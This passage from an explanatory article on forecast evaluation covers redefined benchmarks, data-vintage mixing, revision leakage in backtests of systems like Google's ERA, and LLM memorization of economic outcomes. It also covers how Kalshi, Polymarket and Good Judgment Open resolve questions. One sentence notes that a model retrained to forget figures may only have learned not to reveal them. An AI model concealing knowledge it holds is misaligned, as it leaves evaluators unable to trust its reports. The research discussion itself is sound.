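where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability. The fitting program had also been penalising large values of β, which made the curves too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, so their 50% point lies near the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to just under 12, so the answer to "Does any model have a horizon above 13 hours?" changed from yes to no.

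Other defensible choices would have moved Opus 4.6's horizon further. It is 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR has made public. Since 8 May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is in effect discontinued for a question such as "Will a model reach 40 hours?", though the page still exists.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score, and its publisher replaces the tests as models master them. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* explains that version 4.0, released in January 2026, lowered the top score from 73 to 50 to leave room for improvement. The old scores below come from AIGazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading*, and the new ones from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

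| Model | Before version 4.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |

When Artificial Analysis revised its index, Gemini 3 Pro fell from joint first to third, behind a model it had led by three points. More versions followed in June, August and September. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52 on 17 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the index, and 38 in version 4.3, released a few weeks later.

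The June version, 4.1, also rebased the index's largest component, which uses Elo scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale so that human performance equals 1,000. Only differences between Elo scores carry information. On the usual scale, a 180-point lead, such as Claude Fable 5 had over Claude Opus 4.8, means winning about 74% of comparisons, regardless of the zero point. But a question with a fixed threshold, such as Manifold's *Any LMArena model breaks 1700 Elo by 2027*, depends on the zero point.

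Changing the weights can also change a score. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 gives each of four categories a weight of 25%. Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, which averages 26. Version 4.3 gave agents 30%, coding 20%, science 20% and general ability 30%. I take the knowledge-work category to replace agents, in which case the same results would give 28 with the older weights.

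### Both figures from one vintage

Any comparison between two periods should take both figures from the same vintage. Write X for the measure, t for the later period, s for the earlier one, and "old" and "new" for the two vintages. Someone who takes the later figure from the new vintage and the earlier one from the old gets

X_new(t) − X_old(s) = [X_new(t) − X_new(s)] + [X_new(s) − X_old(s)]

The first bracket is the change being forecast. The second is the effect of the redefinition on the earlier period, which is unrelated to what happened between s and t. For US output in 2023, the mixed calculation gives 22,225 − 20,283 = 1,942 billion dollars, or growth of 44% at an annual rate. Of the 1,942 billion, 113 billion is growth and 1,829 billion comes from the new base year.

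Mixing old and new estimates is harder to notice when the result is plausible. Suppose a question asks whether Claude Opus 4.5 has at least 2.2 times GPT-5's time horizon. The ratio is 289/138 = 2.1 on METR's old estimates and 320/214 = 1.5 on the new ones, so the answer is no on both. A resolver who takes the new value for Opus 4.5 from the current page and the old value for GPT-5 from the question's background text gets 320/138 = 2.3 and wrongly resolves the question to yes.

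Question writers make the same mistake when they set a threshold under one definition and resolve it under another. "Will youth unemployment exceed June's record of 21.3%?" uses a figure from the old definition, so it becomes nearly meaningless once the new rate starts at 14.9%. "Will it exceed the June figure in the same release?" is safer, although forecasters then have to allow for revisions to June as well.

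The rule does not determine which vintage to use. With a threshold of 2 instead of 2.2, the METR question would still resolve to yes on the old estimates and no on the new ones. The rule also does not fix a break inside a single vintage. An evaluator who downloads ACLED's Cameroon data today gets September and October 2025 in one file, but the source is still missing from October.

### Keeping a question alive

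The easiest protection is to name the version in the question, as the two Polymarket markets do with style control. This works only while the publisher keeps updating that version. METR still displays its original series but calculated it only for models up to November 2025, so a question about a 2026 model's result on the original version has no answer. Publishers sometimes freeze parts of a measure themselves. Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis keeps one component's Elo scores fixed inside its official total, while the scores it publishes for that component can change.

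When the old and new versions overlap, an evaluator can link them by converting new values to the old scale:

linked value = new value × (old value in the overlap / new value in the overlap)

For US output, rescaling with the first quarter of 2023 as the overlap gives 22,225 × 20,283/22,112 = 20,387, within one billion dollars of the actual figure. This method works because changing the base year multiplies the figures for neighbouring quarters by almost the same number.

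A single ratio does not reliably convert old scores to new ones on AI measures. The new Artificial Analysis score is 66% of the old one for Gemini 3 Pro, 68% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. An old threshold of 75 therefore converts to between 49.3 and 52.5, depending on which model's ratio is used. GPT-5.2 scores 50 on the new scale, so it passes with Gemini 3 Pro's ratio and fails with the other two. On the old scale it scored 73 and did not pass. For METR's horizons, the geometric mean of the ratios for the seven models in the table is 0.96, but using that average can give a large error for an individual model. It predicts 133 minutes for GPT-5, whose measured value was 214.

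METR extended the trend back to 2019 by linking its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones for later models, without rescaling. This gave a doubling time of 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 before. The close match is limited evidence that the trend held, because the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. If the horizons of the three earlier models had fallen as much in a retest, the trend would be steeper.

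An old and a new series cannot be linked without a period that both cover, as with China's youth unemployment. For ACLED's gaps, an evaluator can partly make up for this by dropping the lost source from the earlier months too and comparing only events that other sources reported. The comparison is then fair, but it provides little information about the Far North.

Organisers can also resolve a question using the successor measure. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) ran from December 2024 to November 2025 and resolved on Arena's rank column. In May 2025 the site changed its layout, and the organisers announced that they would use the new text leaderboard. The question resolved to Google, to which the crowd had given 93%, so the switch probably made little difference to forecasters' scores. Ties went to the model with the higher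 score, which also protected the question against the change in the rank column. In LMArena's example of the new ranking, four models could plausibly be first, three from Anthropic and one from Google. The old column would have put all four in first place, and the tie-break would have chosen Google's, which is also first in the new column.

Resolving a question with a successor measure keeps it in the sample, but forecasters who predicted before the switch may have answered a different question. This mismatch is tolerable when the new measure ranks things in much the same way as the old one and the outcome is not close. Using China's new rate to settle a question written about the old one would be unfair, because the new definition alone could decide the answer.

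### What cancelling does to measured skill

Cancelling a question, as Metaculus and other forecasting sites sometimes do, avoids rewarding anyone for an accident of definition. It also changes the sample. If a share c of the questions is cancelled, the average score on the questions that remain is

S_kept = S_all + c/(1 − c) × (S_all − S_cancelled)

The same formula holds for the gap between two forecasters' scores. Cancelling questions is harmless on average only if the gap would have been about the same on the cancelled questions as on the rest.

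Suppose 20 of 100 questions are cancelled because something unusual happened to the measure. Forecaster 1 always expects things to go on as before. Forecaster 2 answers 50% on those 20. Forecasts are scored with the Brier score, and skill is measured against a baseline that always answers 50%.

| | 80 kept questions | 20 cancelled questions | All 100 | Skill on all 100 | Skill after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
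| Forecaster 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.162 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Cancelling makes both look better and reverses their order.

Whether cancelling questions biases the scores depends on why the measure changed. US prices for October 2025 are missing because of a budget dispute unrelated to inflation, so cancelling those questions mainly reduces the sample size. China suspended its youth unemployment rate after it had reached a new record three months in a row. Artificial Analysis made its index harder after the best models had bunched together near the top of its tests. In cases like the last two, the cancelled questions are disproportionately those where the figure moved fast, and forecasters who expected that get no credit for it.

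Cancelling questions can penalise an honest forecaster. Suppose a rate has a 30% chance of passing a threshold, and that if it does, the agency suspends publication half the time. Of every 100 such questions, 15 resolve to yes, 70 resolve to no, and 15 are cancelled. Only 18% of the scored questions resolve to yes, so a forecaster who states the true 30% scores worse than one who says 18%. An evaluator can estimate the size of this effect by provisionally scoring the cancelled questions on a linked or successor measure and comparing the rankings with and without them.

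## How revised data leak into backtests

Even when an organiser fixes the source, vintage and definition of an outcome, the scores can mismeasure skill if one forecaster used figures that did not exist on the forecast date. This mistake is easy to make in a backtest, as the three-month payroll rule showed, because a series downloaded today and cut off at a past date still contains the publisher's later corrections.

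The newest figures matter most, because publishers correct them most and forecasters rely on them most. Suppose a state's weekly hospital admissions change each week by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20. The first report for each week also contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 30, which the agency corrects a week later. A forecasting rule predicts that next week's admissions will equal this week's. In a backtest on corrected data, its mean squared error is 20² = 400. In real time, the rule uses the uncorrected figure, so its mean squared error is 20² + 30² = 1,300. The typical error is 20 admissions in the backtest and 36 in real time, so the backtest understates it by about 45%.

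For a forecast h weeks ahead, the mean squared error is 400h in the backtest and 400h + 900 in real time. Four weeks ahead, the typical miss is 40 in the backtest and 50 in real time, so the backtest understates it by only 20%. The percentage shrinks for longer forecasts because the missing correction adds the same 900 at every horizon while the ordinary uncertainty grows.

The leak can also lead a tester to choose the wrong system. A more cautious rule uses last week's figure, which the agency has already corrected, instead of this week's. Its mean squared error one week ahead is 800 in both the backtest and real time. The first rule has a lower error in the backtest (400) but a higher one in real time (1,300). A search that tries thousands of forecasting programs and keeps the one with the best backtest score will therefore tend to pick programs that rely too heavily on the newest figure.

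Skilled forecasters estimate what is missing from incomplete reports. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) define this step, *nowcasting*, as the statistical correction of incomplete recent data points. A backtest on corrected data doesn't measure this skill, because there is nothing left to correct.

Part of the bias from revised data cancels when every system in a comparison uses the same revised data, but not when a tester compares a new system's backtest with forecasts that other teams submitted live, before the revisions.

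### An AI system against the CDC's ensemble

Teams from universities, companies and government send weekly forecasts of new hospital admissions to the CDC's COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They predict 23 quantiles for each of 52 US states and territories, for the current week and each of the next three. The Hub combines the submissions into an ensemble, which has usually been the benchmark other models try to beat.

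Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues tested a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) on this task in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), which *Nature* published in May 2026. In ERA, a language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs and scores it. A search algorithm then picks an earlier program for the language model to rewrite, balancing high scores against less explored branches. Each search for the COVID-19 task tried 2,000 programs.

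The team moved through the 2024/25 season in steps. At each step, the search scored programs by their WIS on the previous six weeks, and the program with the best score forecast the next two. These forecasts had an average WIS of 25.9 over the season, 11% better than the CDC ensemble's 29.1.

Aygün and colleagues used the data available on 1 May 2025 for every step, and acknowledge in their methods section that they ignored differences from the data available on each forecast date. For a forecast in late December 2024, the system trained its programs, chose the winner and started the forecast using figures that hospitals had had four months to correct. The Hub's teams had only the figures published by that week.

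In their supplement, Aygün and colleagues plotted forecasts for California, Florida, New York, Oklahoma and Washington DC against the observed admissions. They concluded that the lower WIS came from better prediction, not statistical artefacts.

Bracher and Funk reached the opposite conclusion in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. They noticed that in some of those plots, especially for Washington DC, the ensemble's forecasts did not line up with the data points just before them, which is what one would expect if the ensemble had started from different numbers. The Google team shared its forecasts, and Bracher and Funk sorted the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last available data point later changed. The table gives Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's, so a value below 1 means Google did better.

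| Change in last data point (%) | Share of cases | WIS ratio | Change in last data point (admissions) | Share of cases | WIS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 20% | 1.00 | 0–1 | 27% | 1.01 |
| 1–5 | 21% | 0.92 | 1–5 | 21% | 0.95 |
| 5–10 | 20% | 0.95 | 5–10 | 13% | 0.99 |
| 10–25 | 22% | 0.90 | 10–25 | 20% | 0.91 |
| 25–380 | 18% | 0.69 | 25–603 | 19% | 0.81 |

Where the last data point barely changed, the two were level. The 31% advantage mentioned earlier is the 0.69 in the bottom row.

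Much of the overall gain came from a few cases. The nine with the largest corrections, 0.6% of the sample, account for 20% of the total difference, with an average WIS of 88 for Google and 189 for the ensemble. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounts for 28%. On that date Google's WIS was 49 and the ensemble's was 73. Hospital data for the holiday weeks are especially prone to revision.

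Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains virtually the whole gain. The right half of the table supports this well, since Google's WIS was only 2% lower in the 61% of cases where the last data point changed by at most 10 admissions. The left half supports it less clearly, because Google did 8% better where the change was between 1% and 5%. This is likely because 3% of a large state's admissions can be dozens of patients, and the WIS measures error in numbers of patients rather than as a percentage.

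Bracher and Funk's evidence is still a correlation. Large corrections cluster around holidays, when admissions are also harder to predict, so a better model could gain most in those weeks without any leak. They analysed existing forecasts instead of rerunning ERA on archived data, which would have separated the two explanations. But a system with a real 11% advantage should have shown some of it in the weeks with almost no correction, and ERA showed none.

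Aygün and colleagues also reported 14 strategies written by ERA that beat the ensemble on three forecast dates in April 2025, in the last weeks of the season. On those dates ERA's main model scored 14.39, worse than the ensemble's 12.85, and the best strategy, a hybrid of two existing methods, scored 11.63. Hospitals had only a few weeks to correct the April figures by 1 May, so the main model probably had less of an information advantage than in December. Three dates are too few to rule out chance.

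### The same models on both kinds of data

The rerun missing for ERA has been done for simpler models. In *Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues forecast COVID-19 case rates in 306 US hospital regions. Their basic model was an autoregression, and each of the others added one indicator to it, such as symptom surveys or insurance claims. They ran every model once on the data available at the time of each forecast and once on finalised data.

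Seven days ahead, every model's WIS was at least 8% higher with the data available at the time than with the revised data. The gap shrank at longer horizons, as it did in the admissions example.

The size of the leak differed between models, which is more serious when ranking them. Two of the indicators both measured the share of outpatient visits mainly about COVID-like symptoms, using claims from different providers. Models with these indicators performed almost identically on finalised data but very differently on the data available at the time, because one provider's claims arrived much later. A tester with only finalised data would have called the indicators interchangeable, and a health agency that then chose the slower one would have had worse forecasts.

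McDonald and colleagues had only finalised values of the Google search indicator, so they used those in both runs of a model that included it. The difference in the model's scores between the runs therefore came entirely from revisions to the case counts.

### A live season

A prospective test removes this leak because forecasters cannot use corrections that have not yet happened. Google entered such a test for the 2025/26 respiratory season, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google's flu ensemble among the models whose teams submitted forecasts.

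Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that the system wrote models for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which the team combined into ensembles. These consistently matched or beat the CDC's own ensembles, even for RSV, which had little past data to learn from. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk also describe them as top of all three leaderboards.

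Nicholas Reich runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards. He is also a consultant on the Google project, as Google Research (2026) disclosed in April, and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. These ties call for some care, but teams submit their forecasts before the outcomes are known, so the leaderboard results are much harder to distort than a backtest. There was no public RSV leaderboard in April, so Google relied on its own analysis for that disease.

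The live season does not confirm the 11% from the backtest. The team had changed the method substantially and now combined many programs instead of picking one winner. Bracher and Funk also note that the relative performance of forecasters can change markedly from season to season. The leaderboards used a slightly different score, the WIS on the logarithm of admissions. On that scale a 10% error counts about the same in Wyoming as in California, whereas large states dominate the original WIS. There is therefore good evidence of ERA's skill in 2025/26, but its advantage in 2024/25 remains unknown.

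### Leakage through a model's weights

A forecasting program that ERA writes uses only the data it is given. A language model also draws on its *weights*, the numbers set during training, which can hold figures from any text in the training data. If a tester asks it to forecast 2015 inflation, it may recall the actual figures, which may include later revisions.

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested this in *Total Recall?* with Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 language model, without internet access. They asked it for past values of US output growth, requesting the first release in some prompts and the fully revised figure in others. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers, then calculated which weighted average of the two published figures best matched the answers for 1980 to 2019.

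| What the prompt asked for | Weight on first release | Weight on revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 66% | 34% |
| Revised figure | 41% | 59% |

Suppose growth in some quarter was 2% on first release and 4% after revision. With these weights, the model would give about 2.7% when asked for the first release and 3.2% when asked for the revised figure. So a tester who asks the model to act as a forecaster from that time starts it from a number that already includes about a third of the later correction. Crane and colleagues find this mixing unsurprising because much of the text that language models learn from has no clear date.

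Crane and colleagues also checked whether data from later quarters affected the model's answers. They asked the model for the first release of a quarter's growth, told it to use no data from later periods, and compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise (actual growth minus the forecast in the Philadelphia poll). With controls for recent and expected growth, each extra point of surprise in the next quarter was associated with an answer about 0.16 points higher, over 1990 to 2024 excluding 2020. Without the controls there was no significant relationship, so they call the evidence preliminary.

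A simulated forecaster must also correctly identify which data had been published by a given day. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues told the model that it was 5 p.m. on that day and asked for the latest month with published data in each of 13 monthly series. A day counted as a problem for a series if more than half of the answers named a month that the agency had not yet published. That happened on fewer than 7% of days for consumer prices, the worst series. Because the mistakes fell on different days for different series, at least one series was wrong on 20.2% of days.

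The model's errors often had an understandable cause. For example, it placed the jobs report for December 2014 on the usual date, but the report came out a week later, on 9 January 2015. It also made the opposite mistake, naming old data when newer figures were out. Crane and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the model to name a new release whenever it was at least 51% sure. Accuracy improved for construction spending but fell for consumer prices, where the model now named unpublished data more often.

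These mistakes can offset each other. When Crane and colleagues had the model forecast one quarter ahead as if it were at a past date, its errors for 1995 to 2019 were similar to those of the Philadelphia poll and often somewhat smaller. This result could come from a model that forecasts well without using leaked outcomes, but it could equally come from one that has memorized the outcomes partially and inaccurately.

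### Why instructions do not help

A tester wants to know what a model trained only on information up to date t would have forecast, but the model being tested was trained on everything up to its *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data end. If that model has already seen the outcome, an accurate forecast may reflect skill or memory, and an inaccurate one may reflect a lack of skill or a prompt that told the model to answer as if it didn't know the outcome. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that the forecasts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

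Their main experiment used GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff is October 2023. They told it to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US output growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%, a threshold that splits past quarters roughly in half.

| Period | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Before the pretended cutoff in 2010 | 97.6% |
| After 2010, before the real cutoff | 98.0% |
| After the real cutoff | 40% |

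The instruction made no visible difference, and the apparent skill disappeared once the model could no longer have seen the answers. The 40% figure is imprecise because statisticians had published fewer than ten quarters of output growth since the cutoff, but it is far below 98% and no better than guessing.

Hiding names and dates, another common remedy, may not stop a model from recognising the data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' calls with investors after removing names, numbers, places and dates. The model identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and found the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls. Economic series may be just as recognisable. Output that falls at an annual rate of about 30% in one quarter and rebounds by about as much in the next can only be the US in 2020.

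Retraining a model to forget revised figures does not show that the leak is gone, because the tester cannot tell whether the model has lost the information or only learned not to reveal it. A failed attempt to extract a figure does not prove that it is absent, because another prompt might bring it out.

Leakage can affect time-series models too. Aygün and colleagues also tested ERA on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 28 datasets for forecasting models. In August 2025 the benchmark's organisers had to redefine the "zero-shot" category, meant for models that forecast a series without training on it, because test data had leaked widely into models trained on a large shared collection.

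### Good backtests, poor live forecasts

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in a backtest and in real time. In the backtest, they used prompts to place the model in the past, and its forecasts were comparable to existing benchmarks. The forecasts they collected in real time, before the figures came out, were largely inaccurate and stale.

Crane and colleagues' results suggest one reason for staleness. Claude Sonnet 3.5's errors in recalling most economic series roughly doubled over the year before its knowledge cutoff, probably because books and papers about a period appear only months or years later. After the cutoff, its estimates followed a smooth trend and missed the weak output growth of early 2025. A live forecast therefore starts from the years the model remembers worst, while a backtest set in 2010 draws on those it remembers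 best. Putting the latest figures in the prompt might reduce the staleness, but it would not make the backtest more trustworthy.

These studies tested older models, and newer ones may confuse first releases with revisions less often. But better recall would not make backtests safer, because a model that can reproduce first releases exactly will also reproduce more of the outcomes.

### Rebuilding what people knew on a date

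Testers can keep revised figures out of the data they feed into a system by using an archive of vintages like Croushore and Stark's. ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of US economic series, also records when each figure came out. Crane and colleagues used it to check the model's answers about release dates.

A backtest of a payroll forecast made on 4 September 2025, the day before the August report, needs the 1 August vintage of the data. A download from February 2026 would show a loss for June, where the 1 August vintage showed a gain of 14,000. If the forecast was made on 1 August, the tester also needs to know the time it was made, because BLS publishes in the morning.

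The same rule applies to everything the system uses before it issues a forecast. If the tester uses the previous six weeks to choose between programs, as ERA did, each of those six trial forecasts needs its own data vintage. Otherwise the search still favors programs that rely too heavily on the newest figure, even if the final forecast uses the right data. Choosing which figure to score the forecasts against is a separate decision, and a corrected figure is acceptable there.

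For epidemics, Bracher and Funk point to an open repository of COVID-19 indicators, described by Reinhart and colleagues in 2021, that can return past snapshots of the data. They also mention EpiBenchmark, a new tool (version 0.0.1) from the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics. It downloads the outcome data as they stood on a given date and freezes them, so that everyone who reruns a test scores against the same figures.

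Archives of past data versions have gaps. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, had no record of revisions to national data on emergency department visits before spring 2024. It estimated from later data that reports arrive about seven days late and simulated that delay for the earlier period. This removes only part of the leak, because the backtest still uses the corrected figures. Google's data on symptom searches are not revised but have sometimes stopped arriving without warning. Delphi did not simulate those interruptions and described its results with the data as a best case.

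### Training on first releases

An archive also lets a tester depart from the usual practice of training on the newest vintage available at the forecast date. Under that practice, a model learns mostly from revised figures but forecasts from an unrevised one. Clark and McCracken's corrected test accounts for this mismatch.

Koenig, Dolmas and Piger argued in *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting* (2003) that forecasters should generally avoid the usual method of training on revised figures. They recommended training on the figures available at each past date, so that the training data contain the same kind of errors as the data used to forecast. They tested this on an equation that predicts US output growth from monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales. The equation forecast clearly better when trained this way than with the usual method, and it compared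 well with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts.

The benefit depends on whether revisions are noise or news. Take the numbers from the example of Clark and McCracken's test again, with a coefficient of 0.4 on x and a noise variance of 0.5 in its first release, and let the true x have a variance of 1. A model trained on revised data learns 0.4. Applied to a first release, that coefficient passes on too much of the noise and adds 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.080 to the mean squared error. A model trained on first releases learns

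0.4 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.27

and adds only 0.053, a third less. If revisions are news, the right coefficient is 0.4 for both kinds of data, so training on first releases brings no such gain.

For AI systems that learn from many series at once, this approach requires an archive for each series, and few series outside the main economic statistics have one. A developer could apply the approach to a system like ERA by having the system train and select programs on archived vintages, so that programs that nowcast the missing reports would score better.

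### Why an archive cannot clean a trained model

An archive of past data releases can keep later revisions out of a model's inputs, but not out of its weights. If a language model's training data run to 2026, it can still draw on the June job loss that BLS reported later, even when a tester gives it the exact vintage of 1 August 2025. The prompt would show a June gain of 14,000 jobs, while the weights may contain a figure closer to −20,000.

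Lopez-Lira and colleagues see two ways around this problem. One is to use models trained only on text up to a known date. Crane and colleagues note that the existing ones are much smaller and less capable than commercial models, so testing them shows little about the systems people use. The other is to test only on periods after the model's knowledge cutoff. This gives few outcomes for quarterly data, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using such a small sample to check an earlier backtest, because skill and memory can look the same in it.

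The stated cutoff may not be exact either. Crane and colleagues mention that newer text can slip into the training data, and that people who know of later events help train the model in its final stage. A tester can start the test some months after the cutoff, though this makes it even shorter. The tester still needs the archive for that period. A model with a cutoff of June 2025 cannot have memorised the August revision to the June job figure, but a tester who downloads the series in 2026 and puts it in the prompt will give the model the revised figure.

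## How tournaments and prediction markets decide which figure counts

Testers can evaluate a language model on events after its knowledge cutoff by using live questions from forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, whose organisers have already decided which figure counts. Their resolution rules differ on when to read the figure and what to do if it changes or never appears. An exchange has to make final payments to its traders quickly, so it tends to settle early. A forecasting site that mostly awards points can wait, or even change a resolution later.

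### Kalshi and the first release

Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) covers 476 macroeconomic events on Kalshi, with more than 5,000 contracts. Most concern a statistical release, such as monthly inflation or payrolls.

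Under *ECONSTAT*, Kalshi's general terms for economic statistics, a contract settles on the first non-preliminary release, regardless of later revisions, unless the contract explicitly provides otherwise. A contract under these terms on whether payrolls grew by more than 100,000 in June 2025 would have paid out on the 147,000 that BLS published on 3 July, even though BLS later revised the figure to a job loss. The rule rewards traders for predicting what BLS will announce.

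The word "non-preliminary" causes a problem for payrolls, because BLS marks its two newest months of payroll figures as preliminary. Read literally, the rule would settle the June contract on the third estimate, a loss of 13,000. Kalshi's examples suggest that the word means the ordinary first release, since they don't count a revised inflation figure that falls in the right range when the first one did not. *POLITICALECONOMICEVENTS*, Kalshi's terms for contracts that combine several events, has the same problem because it uses the first officially released value but rules out preliminary estimates. An organiser who borrows the rule should replace this wording with the name and date of the publication.

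Kalshi settles its markets soon after deciding their results, which leaves an agency almost no time to correct a figure in between. In *Outcome Determination and Settlement Finality on Kalshi*, Nechepurenko (2026) followed Kalshi markets for two weeks in August 2026. Across 70,979 markets, excluding those that combine several events, final settlement came an average of 322.5 seconds after Kalshi's decision, and the longest wait was just under two hours. Nechepurenko found no market whose result Kalshi changed during the wait, though some changes may be missing from the public record.

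### When no figure appears

Kalshi has used at least two versions of its general terms, and they treat a missing figure differently. Under the earlier version, a contract for "None" could resolve to yes and all the others to no if the agency published nothing by a stated date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that monthly inflation will be above 0.1%, 60% that it will be above 0.2%, and 20% that it will be above 0.3%. If the agency publishes 0.3%, the average Brier score is 0.07. If the agency publishes nothing, as happened with October 2025 prices, and all three contracts resolve to no, the average score is 0.40.

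If a question resolves No when the agency publishes no figure, a forecaster has to multiply each probability by the chance of publication to be calibrated. With a 10% chance of no figure, forecasts of 90%, 60% and 20% become 81%, 54% and 18%. The score then partly measures how well the forecaster predicts a government shutdown.

Kalshi dropped this sentence in the later version. A contract can now stay open for up to three months after the scheduled release, so a late figure can still settle it. Kalshi can end it sooner if the agency announces that it will not publish. If there is still no value, Kalshi decides the payouts under a separate part of its rulebook. The new rule is fairer when a figure is late, but forecasters have to guess how Kalshi will set the payouts if the figure never comes.

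The change also matters to anyone who builds an AI benchmark from old contracts. In *From Public Evidence to Contractual Outcome*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to reconstruct the history of 25 past Kalshi markets. The current rule text was available for all 25, but Nechepurenko could not recover the rule version in force at the time or the official settlement release for any of them. A wider search of 152,694 markets did no better. A tester should therefore save the rule text on the day the AI forecaster answers, because it may be impossible to find later.

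### Contracts on the revision itself

Kalshi also lists contracts on the payroll revisions themselves. If revisions are normally distributed, with the mean of +9,000 and standard deviation of about 64,000 given earlier, BLS's third estimate is lower than its first in about 44% of months. A simple baseline forecaster who always gives a 44% chance of a downward revision would then have an average Brier score of 0.246.

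If payroll revisions are news, nobody should beat this baseline for long, so the contracts are an ongoing test of whether they are news or noise.

A question about a revision has to name the two releases it compares, because the revision to June 2025 payrolls kept growing after the second estimate. A contract that settles on the third estimate still rewards predicting an announcement, just a later one. A tester who asks about both the first release and the revision can measure separately how well a system predicts each.

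### Polymarket and the early earthquake reading

Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, settles many of its contracts through UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the process. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody disputes the answer within a set period of two hours to two days, UMA accepts it. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote over 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose some of their tokens.

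Using the source's figure works well when the source publishes it only once, but the US Geological Survey (USGS) often revises an earthquake's magnitude within hours. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a record of past decisions, describes a dispute over the market "Megaquake before August?". Someone proposed an answer soon after USGS reported a large enough earthquake. The proposal was accurate at the time, but another user disputed it because the magnitude could still change.

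The earthquake was probably the one off Kamchatka on 29 July 2025. EMSC's *Mw 8.8 KAMCHATKA PENINSULA on July 29th 2025 at 23:24 UTC* (2025) gives its magnitude as 8.8, and Polymarket defines a megaquake as magnitude 8.0 or more. Orrery's *The market moved*, a page that tracked the market, shows USGS as the source and a price of 100 cents for yes. If this was the earthquake, later data confirmed the proposed answer, and the dispute only delayed it.

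Three other earthquake markets show how Polymarket's rules treat revisions.

| Market | How the rule treats revised magnitudes |
|---|---|
| Struct's *Megaquake by August 31* (2025) | No period stated |
| Struct's *Megaquake by June 30?* (2026) | Counts revisions for 24 hours after USGS registers the earthquake |
| Orrery's *Will a 7.5+ earthquake occur worldwide by September 30?* (2026) | Counts revisions until the end of the third day after the market's deadline |

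Suppose USGS first gives an earthquake a magnitude of 8.0, lowers it to 7.9 after ten hours and raises it back to 8.0 a week later. If the rules state no period for revisions, a quick proposal could settle the question of whether the earthquake reached 8.0 as yes. With the 24-hour period, the answer is no. With the period that runs past the deadline, the answer is yes if the deadline is at least a week away.

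A revision period tied to the deadline also gives USGS longer to revise some earthquakes than others. Under the September rule, USGS has 44 days to revise the magnitude of an earthquake on 20 August, but only three for one late on 30 September. The rule is unclear about earthquakes that USGS lists late. According to one sentence, they settle on the first "preferred" magnitude, but according to another, revisions count until the end of the extended period.

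According to Polymarket Guide, voters generally prefer final data when the rules don't specify which figure to use. However, a proposal that was valid when it was made can stand even if contradictory data appear later. If nobody proposes an answer before the new data appear, voters consider all the evidence. The result can therefore depend on how quickly someone proposes an answer, which is unrelated to forecasting skill.

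Nechepurenko distinguishes two dates. A question is *first decidable* when the rules and the public evidence leave only one possible answer, and *stably decidable* once that answer will no longer change before settlement. A stated waiting period delays first decidability, so fewer answers change afterwards.

### Waiting before reading the source

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, waits longer to resolve a question based on a database that fills in slowly. Its question *how many total fatalities will occur in the US* (2026) asks about deaths from conflicts and protests in the 52 weeks from 3 January 2026, as recorded by ACLED. The site will check the data no sooner than 19 January 2027, 18 days after the last week ends. By that date, ACLED will have had about a year to record deaths from January 2026, but only about three weeks to record those from the final week. A careful forecaster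 therefore has to predict how complete the December records will be as well as how many people will die.

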